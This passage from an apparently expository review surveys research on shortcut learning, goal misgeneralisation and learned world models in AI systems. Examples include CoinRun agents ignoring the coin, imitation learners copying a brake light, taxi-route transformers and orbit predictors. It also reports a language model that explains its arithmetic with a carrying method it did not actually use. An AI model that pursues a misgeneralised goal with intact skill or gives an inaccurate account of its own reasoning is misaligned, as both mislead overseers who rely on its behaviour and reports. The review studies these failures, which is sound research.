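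Their more demanding condition is robustness to interventions on every relevant variable. They expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have less complete models. They also assume that the agent's decision leaves the world unchanged, which excludes most tasks with several steps. This assumption may not be necessary, since *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", when actions affect the outcome through the world.

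The theorems assume wide success and the earlier arguments assume narrow success, so they do not contradict each other. The theorems also do not guarantee that training will produce the causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data cannot identify this model, no agent can learn it from the data, so none can become robust in this sense. For example, nobody could learn what switch B does from the caretaker's habits alone. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that present agents built on language models have only partial and implicit world models, spread across their weights, prompts, tools and controlling software, as one would expect of agents that are competent at many things but not uniformly so.

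### How well the explanations fit people

The argument about lost data fits people most closely. The baker who keeps the honey after a good cake, and the wheel makers who inherit only fast wheels, never see the failures that would have corrected them. People also show something like underspecification. The volunteers who learned the same fruit drinks almost perfectly gave opposite answers about new ones. But those differences were partly systematic, because remembering digits during training made people rely more on similarity, whereas changing a model's random seed adds no comparable load.

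The bit count resembles the instance explanation of the sugar factory, in which five remembered pairs take the place of an equation. The count does not capture cognitive load. Lange and Kording suggest that limited working memory is one reason people focus on pairs of things and settle for "good-enough" causal models. A large network often has ample capacity for the rule but still learns a shortcut, because nothing in its training favours the rule.

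Simplicity bias matches the human results less well than it first seems to. In the allergy task, the opposites rule gives the shorter description, yet people under load still went by similarity. The shortest description is not always the easiest to learn, for networks or for people, so a theory based on description length has to measure length by what a particular learner finds easy.

The second theorem implies that an agent must have a model to succeed at many distant goals, but people who explored the tank of sea animals built up such knowledge before they had any goal. Lange and Kording emphasise this kind of curiosity, and also that people test hypotheses by intervening and carry causal knowledge from one type of object to a similar one, such as from cups to bowls. A person who suspects the caretaker's lamp can flip C alone, whereas a network trained on a fixed record of the caretaker's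 flips cannot run that test.

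## Changing the environment or the inputs after training

A researcher can test a trained system for a shortcut, without changing the system, by separating two things that always went together in its training and seeing which one its behaviour follows.

### The coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random reachable places. It still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

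The score alone does not show this clearly, because a character that keeps running right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A blind policy that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The researchers also watched the agent play, and in one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

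The agent might have learned to reach the wall or simply to keep moving right. To find out which, Koch and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. But the agent's critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic had therefore learned a different shortcut from the part of the agent that chooses its moves.

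### Keeping the skill but not the goal

The researchers later adopted the name goal misgeneralisation for this kind of failure, in which an agent stays capable in new conditions but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps predict its behaviour, without assuming that the agent represents the goal internally.

Koch and colleagues argue that this matters for safety because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, as when a self-driving car fails to brake. An agent that keeps its skill can use it to bring about an outcome nobody wanted, and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. They overstate the contrast a little, since accidents can also be catastrophic. But skilful failures may be harder to recognise, and they can happen even when the reward is specified correctly, as it was throughout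 in CoinRun.

CoinRun is weak evidence that an agent has a goal, because an agent that runs through the wall may just have a habit of moving right. In a more convincing experiment by the same group, an agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The layout changed from maze to maze, so a habit of moving in one direction cannot explain this behavior.

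In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. This is not clearly a mistake because the agent's training, like the pictures of stars and moons, fit more than one rule.

### How many exceptions are enough

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The more often the coin's position was random in training, the less often the agents ignored the coin in the test. Randomizing it in even 2% of levels cut the failure by about two thirds. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in just the last 20% of the level could find coins throughout the level.

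Other tasks need more exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward. Training that only approximately maximises average reward may never correct such a small loss. With mazes sampled at random, the mouse kept favouring the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. A version of the keys and chests task also needed about 10% exceptions. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, exceptions in 1% of mazes were enough to teach the mouse to follow the cheese rather than the dish.

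The researchers compared training on randomly sampled mazes with training on mazes chosen by a second program. The program picks the mazes where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has little regret in ordinary mazes and a lot in the exceptions, so the program keeps choosing exceptions until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. The researchers proved that an agent trained to within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret will also be within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels.

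Real training only approaches this ideal. The strongest version could edit mazes and had access to the best possible score in each. It worked well even when only one training maze in 100,000 was an exception. When the same program had to estimate the best score in the keys and chests task, it did worse than random sampling. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the exceptional levels.

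A person can sometimes supply the missing information directly. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore 50 test levels without any reward. Their software then proposed two possible goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The 100,000 training levels had not shown which goal was intended. A person made one choice between two pictures and picked the coin. After practising with that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

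### The brake light

In imitation learning, a program learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

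Suppose a recording has ten frames a second, and in one minute the driver brakes once, for three seconds. A light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A network that copies the light is wrong in only two of the 600 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. When this network drives the car, it never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is on, and only its own braking can turn the light on.

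A causal diagram shows why the recording is misleading. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect.

pedestrian a moment ago → driver braked a moment ago → brake light on now

pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian ahead now → driver brakes now

The light and the driver's braking occur together because both depend on what happened a moment earlier, not because the light causes the braking. That earlier moment is a confounder, or common cause. Once the network drives, its own earlier actions control the light, so the light no longer provides any information about pedestrians. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on the road, so it can drive better even though it has less information.

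The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a real experiment in a realistic driving game. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with the same design and gave only one of them a history of the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
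| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the expert better in recordings held back from training, but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in collisions is less certain than the others. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern in three Atari games by displaying the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. Networks given the number predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as networks without it or never played as well.

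The remedy is to intervene. If someone switched the brake light on by hand, the expert would not brake, which would show that the light does not cause the braking. With n inputs, any subset could be the true causes, so there are 2ⁿ possibilities, or over a billion with 30 inputs. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset while the rest were hidden. They let it play with different subsets and used its scores to estimate how much each input helped. They assumed that these contributions add up, so they did not need to try every subset.

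In two simple control tasks, this method found the true causes after tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Another version asked the expert what to do in situations where the possible policies disagreed most. This version helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. Both versions work less well when a single input mixes causes with irrelevant cues. The researchers tested both only on cues they had added themselves.

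Later work has not produced a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several related failures, such as a driving policy that takes the car's speed as an input and learns to keep a stopped car stopped. Each has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert during training. The paper also notes that some researchers attribute the failures to the learner's actions taking it into situations the expert never met, rather than to confusion about causes. Under either explanation, accuracy on the expert's recordings should overstate how well the learner can drive.

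### A household task with the observations removed

ALFWorld is a set of text games about household tasks, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, an agent receives a description of what is there and a list of the actions it can take. Trained language models complete about 90% of the tasks, and researchers have taken this as evidence that the models act on what they observe.

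*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this assumption with a simple script called Patrol. It searches places in a fixed order, based on how often each kind of object turned up in each kind of place in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is present. Once it finds the target, it follows a fixed sequence of steps for that type of task. Patrol solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, while the benchmark's hand-written expert solved 90.3%.

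A second version of Patrol, which read only the list of actions and not the observations, also solved every unseen game. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is there. At each stop, the benchmark therefore requires an agent to know only whether the object it needs is there, which both the observation and the list of actions show.

Chen and Chen then tested trained agents by changing one or both sources of information. The strongest agent used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model.

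| Change to the game | What it tests | Unseen games solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary success | 91.8% |
| Every observation is empty | Whether the list is enough | 74.6% |
| The list offers the target everywhere | Whether the observation is enough | 83.6% |
| Both of these changes | What the agent can do when neither source shows where the target is | 23.9% |
| 30% of the agent's manipulations of objects silently fail | Whether it notices failed actions | 87.3% |
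| The task includes a true hint about the location | Whether it uses what it is told | 99.3% |
| The task includes a false hint | Whether it recovers from wrong information | 64.9% |

The agent reached 74.6% without observations, but it still had an accurate list, which is all that Patrol needs. The result shows that the agent can often succeed without observations, but not that it ignores them when they are available. The large drop when both sources were unreliable suggests that it normally uses both.

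The agent's response to failed actions is better evidence that it lacks something. When an action failed and the game replied "Nothing happens," the agent repeated the action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved most games because it noticed the problem later, when its next action was impossible, but this added 7.4 steps per game. Patrol fell to 33.6% under the same conditions, and adding one instruction to repeat failed actions brought it back to 100%.

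The false hint sent the agent to the wrong place first in every unseen game. Following the hint is sensible if the agent has no evidence that it is false. But an agent that had learned to search should then look elsewhere, so the fall of 27 percentage points suggests that this agent often failed to recover within the 50-step limit.

In a further test, Chen and Chen removed the list entirely, and no agent solved any game. This was partly because the list also supplies the exact wording of the actions. Without it, the agent would write "coffee table 1" where the game required "coffeetable 1", so Chen and Chen did not count the result as evidence about perception.

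Another test changed either the observation or the list at single moments within games and measured how far the probability of the correct action moved, from 0 if the agent ignored the change to 1 if it followed it completely. The 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.50 for changes to the observation and 0.25 for changes to the list. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent with the same type of training scored 0.24 and 0.44, so it relied more on the list than on the observation.

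These agents had never encountered misleading lists or silent failures in training, so they may have failed because the conditions were unfamiliar. Chen and Chen suggest testing this by training another agent on the altered games. Both models are also small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Larger models and more varied training

In ALFWorld, the larger agent solved more of the unaltered games than the smaller one (91.8% against 79.1%), but not when both sources of information were unreliable (23.9% against 25.4%). Neither agent responded much to reports that an action had failed. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 language models in games with hidden causes. Models could survive well without understanding the causes, and more computation for reasoning did not consistently help.

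In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing models on more than 8,300 hours of human play and report that causal reasoning improves with scale. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which part of the correct output is already in the input. Copying that part then solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data will remove the shortcut.

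Training on more varied levels does help agents complete new levels of the same kind. In *Stack more levels* (2026), an agent rewarded for running through Mario levels completed 9.1% of unseen levels when it had trained on few levels and 64.8% when it had trained on many. Another agent, rewarded for killing enemies, peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 training levels and fell to 68.0% with 50,000, perhaps because it had less practice on each level. These results show narrow generalisation, since an agent could achieve them with a shortcut that works on every level the generator produces, such as running right in CoinRun.

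Research on robots shows why the type of variety matters. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When they instructed three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with its own setting and tasks, so a policy can infer the task from the setting without using the instruction.

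For two datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the researchers derived a measure of how much the viewpoint reveals about the task:

shared information = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, in every combination, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third.

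Variety without those combinations can make performance worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. They also trained a policy for a real robot arm on one task seen from one camera and a second task seen from another. When they swapped the cameras, it succeeded in 20% of attempts. After they added recordings of a third task seen from both cameras, it succeeded in 75% and no longer used the shortcut. The new recordings helped with the first two tasks even though they showed neither task from a new angle.

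### Shortcuts that nobody thinks to test

Changing the environment can reveal a shortcut only if someone thinks to break it. The version of Patrol that reads observations solves every game when the list is misleading, so a tester who stopped there might conclude that it responds properly to its surroundings. A test with silent failures shows that it does not check its own actions. With the extra instruction it passes that test too, but it still depends on objects being in the usual places, and Chen and Chen expect such a routine to do worse where layouts are less regular.

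Xing and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. They showed that policies trained on the large robot collection take shortcuts, but did not identify which ones.

Automatic searches can find exceptions that a person would miss, but only among the changes they are able to make. When every training maze had the cheese in the corner, the program of Abdel Sadek and colleagues could teach the mouse to follow the cheese only if someone had decided in advance to let the program move the cheese.

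## Reconstructing what a trained model has learned

Researchers can leave the task unchanged and try to recover what a model has learned, either by examining the numbers inside the network or by reconstructing the map or law that its outputs imply.

### Memorising first and generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a network can learn a rule long after it has memorised its examples. They used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network saw part of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97 and had to fill in the rest. The numbers were represented by arbitrary symbols, so the input didn't show which numbers were close together.

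The network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to do equally well there. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who tested the network at 10,000 steps would have correctly concluded that it had so far only memorised its training examples.

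For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training, helped generalisation most. It more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the alternatives.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds two numbers modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network places each number on a circle, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles.

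A 12-hour clock shows the idea. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

For 9 + 5, the first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock, score almost as high, at 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, places these neighbours further from the right answer.

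| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score on the 30° circle | Score on the 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 numbers, one step round the slowest circle is only about 3°, so neighbouring answers would score almost the same. The network used five faster circles, on which one step is about 45°, 112°, 131°, 134° and 166°. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would each score about −2.

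To check that the network relied on this procedure, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five circles, which they call frequencies, greatly increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

Once the researchers knew the finished procedure, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. In one test, they kept only the five frequencies and measured how well the network did. In another, they removed those five and tested the network on sums it had trained on. Removing them should hardly affect a network that has memorised the answers.

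For the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network only memorised. From then until round 9,400, its ordinary loss stayed flat on both training sums and new ones, but the two measures changed as the network began to do better with the five frequencies alone and came to depend on them for its answers to the training sums. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only later, between rounds 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

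For thousands of rounds, the network had learned a growing part of the rule while its scores on new sums suggested that it had learned none. The memorised answers masked what it had learned. However, the researchers could not have used the two measures to make a forecast, because they derived both from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this type of research, describes this as typical of such measures.

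The review also describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising part of the network competes with a generalising part, and weight decay favours whichever produces the answers more efficiently. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples.

The long delay before a network generalises may depend on how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced late generalisation in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. According to the review, the size of the network's starting weights determined whether the delay occurred.

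### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from whatever sums appear in their training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models do it, including Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a memorised table.

Their running example is 226 − 68. They ran the model on this problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how the answer changed. They repeated this for each component to find the parts that matter, then narrowed these down to individual neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

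The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a simple pattern that the neuron responds to. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each slightly raises the scores of the answers that go with its pattern. No single neuron identifies 158, but many of them raise its score, so it ends up with the highest total.

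The researchers then disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other sums. The drop was only partial because the model uses several patterns for each sum. When the researchers disabled neurons for many of a sum's patterns at once, accuracy collapsed.

The researchers examined copies of the model Pythia that its developers had published from throughout its training. The same kinds of neurons accounted for the model's arithmetic at every stage they examined. These neurons built up gradually, with no sign of a late switch to a general procedure.

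Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two limits to this finding. They defined the patterns themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on something less tidy. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes the usual written method of working one digit at a time hard to learn. A model that reads separate digits might work differently. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) shows that a small transformer trained only on addition can learn a complete procedure for adding long numbers. The researchers verified everything the model does.

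In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the model out of parts that are easier to interpret, traced how those parts affected one another, and tested their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not the method they had found inside it.

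If the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, the two routes together always give the correct sum without carrying, so it would be premature to call this a shortcut. The estimate can be fairly rough for two-digit numbers, but for six-digit numbers it must be accurate to within a few parts in a million, so the two routes would probably fail there without further help.

The model also uses the last-digit route outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the same component active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out the year after 1959, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36, which ends in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The component was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had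 to predict the minute at which an observation ended. A partial rule can therefore generalise broadly within the part of the problem it covers.

### A map with impossible streets

Looking inside a model is laborious, so a researcher may want to infer what it has learned from its answers alone. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests for this and tried them on models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan.

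Each training example was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. The researchers trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with the length of each street randomly varied, and a third on random walks. On new pairs of places, between 96% and 99% of each model's routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

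Valid directions are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may allow the same moves until much later in the game, so a test has to cover long continuations.

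They used two such tests. The first compares two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The same directions can follow either route, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The second takes routes to two different intersections and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are possible from only one of them. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1%.

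| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place, same continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Different places, different continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes when 1% of turns are random | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are random | 8% | 3% | 100% |
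| Valid routes when 75% of turns are random | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The last three rows show what happened when the researchers sometimes replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, as a closed road might. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. Replacing one turn in a hundred caused nearly a third of the first model's routes to fail.

The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They kept every intersection in its true place and added a new street only when a route could not be drawn using real ones. Even the random-walk model produced a tangled map, with some streets labelled north-west that ran east and others that would need flyovers to cross other streets. Random errors could not account for this, because when the researchers inserted them into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

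### Solving almost every puzzle except the easiest

A similar failure is easy to see in the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small transformer on a million solutions, each listing a randomly scrambled board followed by a solving program's moves. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It had not memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

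Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed the same way on an already solved board, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training examples would be unlikely to start with even one. Boards this rare almost never come up in a random test either, which explains the high test score. Their rarity does not fully explain the failure, because each of the million training solutions passed through a board one move from solved, though none started from one. The right move depends only on the board, but the model's move also depended on how the board was reached. The taxi models failed the first of their two tests in the same way, when they accepted different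 continuations after two routes to the same place.

### The map inside the taxi model

A person with a perfect street map will still give bad directions if they are mistaken about where they are, so a wrong turn by a model doesn't necessarily mean its map is wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the taxi model trained on random walks and concluded that it had a good map but made errors because it misjudged its location.

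The researchers first averaged the network's internal activity over many visits to each intersection, which gave a characteristic pattern for each. From these patterns they could tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. A simple formula fitted to the network's activity also recovered connections between intersections. Given a place and a legal move, it identified the next intersection 89% of the time.

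A network may not use information that researchers can read out of it, so the researchers also tested whether the model used the location pattern. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its location with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. If the model used the pattern, it should choose the turn that would be right from the false location. It did so more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

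A separate mechanism indicates the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. Even in this small model, representing the streets correctly and finding a route are separate abilities.

The errors arose because thousands of location patterns overlap in a small part of the network's activity. If the signal for the true location is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model chooses a turn that would be legal there. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

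Weak signals were more common in the original tests than in training. Test journeys covered a median of 32 moves, while training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination. Situations late in a ride and still far from the goal made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already restricted the test to distances like those in training, to measure the model's learned map rather than its ability to plan.

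When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With detours, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score on the test with two routes to one place rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The repair removed about two thirds of the illegal rides but only about a quarter of the failures with detours, so their diagnosis is convincing but incomplete.

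It also applies only to the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest routes, the researchers could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, although both had a working compass. For these two, the original conclusion that they found excellent routes without anything like a full street map holds up well. The same method did find a map in the random-walk model, so its failure to find one in the other two is evidence, though not proof, that they lack one.

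The difference between the models resembles the sea-animal tank experiment, in which people who explored learned more about the system than people who had a target. Unlike shortest routes, random walks include moves off the best route. The random-walk model also had far more training data, which could explain part of its advantage. But the model trained on varied shortest routes was the same size as the random-walk model and had 1.7 billion tokens (the separate items in its training sequences), yet it did no better on most measures than a much smaller model trained on 120 million.

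### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also covers falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law that explains them.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). To find out what the model had learned, they trained it a little further on a new task and observed how it handled cases the new data didn't cover, rather than examining its internal workings.

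The simplest example of this test is a walk along a line of five positions, starting at the first. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, show the model a few walks labelled by where they end, and ask it to label others. A model that goes by position should give these two walks the same label, whatever the labels are. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.48 for treating walks to the same place alike and 0.68 for telling different places apart, even though the moves it predicted were always legal.

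For the orbits, the new task was to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the force as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After further training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. They did this for five sets of systems and got five different formulas, none of them sensible. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not even include the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the search itself was not to blame.

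Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such models learn instead when they further trained a model on the board game Othello to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The model often produced the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board. That is enough to predict legal moves, but learning only this much limits what the model can learn next. Across several types of network, those that did better on the labelling test were also better at new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

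### Finding Kepler when looking for Newton

A model could fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to how it received its data. The model read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the researchers could recover the coordinates from these symbols only roughly (R² of 0.86). Without accurate positions, a model cannot work out accurate distances or the forces that depend on them.

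They then trained transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added to keep small errors from building up. What these models learned depended on how much of the past they could use. The figures measure how accurately the researchers could read each quantity from the network's activity.

| Positions the model could use | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
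|---|---|---|
| The last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| The last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The model given a long history of positions apparently fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Kepler might have. The model given only two positions could not fit an ellipse, and it computed something equivalent to Newton's force. The first model made better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour fitting an ellipse over computing the force.

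Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-fitting model as effectively memorising its training data. This seems to understate what the model learned, because Kepler's ellipse is a rule that covers every orbit of a single planet round a fixed sun, including orbits outside the training data. It is not a causal rule, because it does not give the planet's new path if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. The researchers expect the force-based model to perform better in situations unlike its training, but they call this speculation and did not test it. They also did not alter the network's internal representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's location.

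Like most work of this kind, their method would miss a correct law that a model had learned but no physicist has thought of. They could find ellipses because they knew what an ellipse is and looked for one.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these networks performed a single task and were tiny by current standards. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Larger models use more mechanisms to solve harder problems, and the mechanisms can overlap. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, represented Texas internally as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. But the model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In such cases, there is no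 single answer to whether the model reasons or takes a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Tests that use only a model's outputs are easier to apply to large models. Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about the order in which three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues would fit, scoring 0.21 out of 1. So in 2024 the gap between solving a task and tracking its state also appeared in a large model. Like the taxi model's score, this one does not show where the inconsistency comes from.

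Size may matter less than training data and design. In the taxi task, Beckmann and colleagues found that a random-walk model a quarter as wide as the large one completed 77.5% of journeys with detours, compared with 63.1% for the large model. The large model had about as good an internal map but lost track of its location three times as often.

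## Asking a model for the rule, and giving it the rule

A language model, unlike the taxi model, can answer questions in words, so researchers can ask it for the rule behind its answer. They can also tell it the rule and test whether it then succeeds. Berry and Broadbent did much the same with people when they combined questionnaires with verbal instruction.

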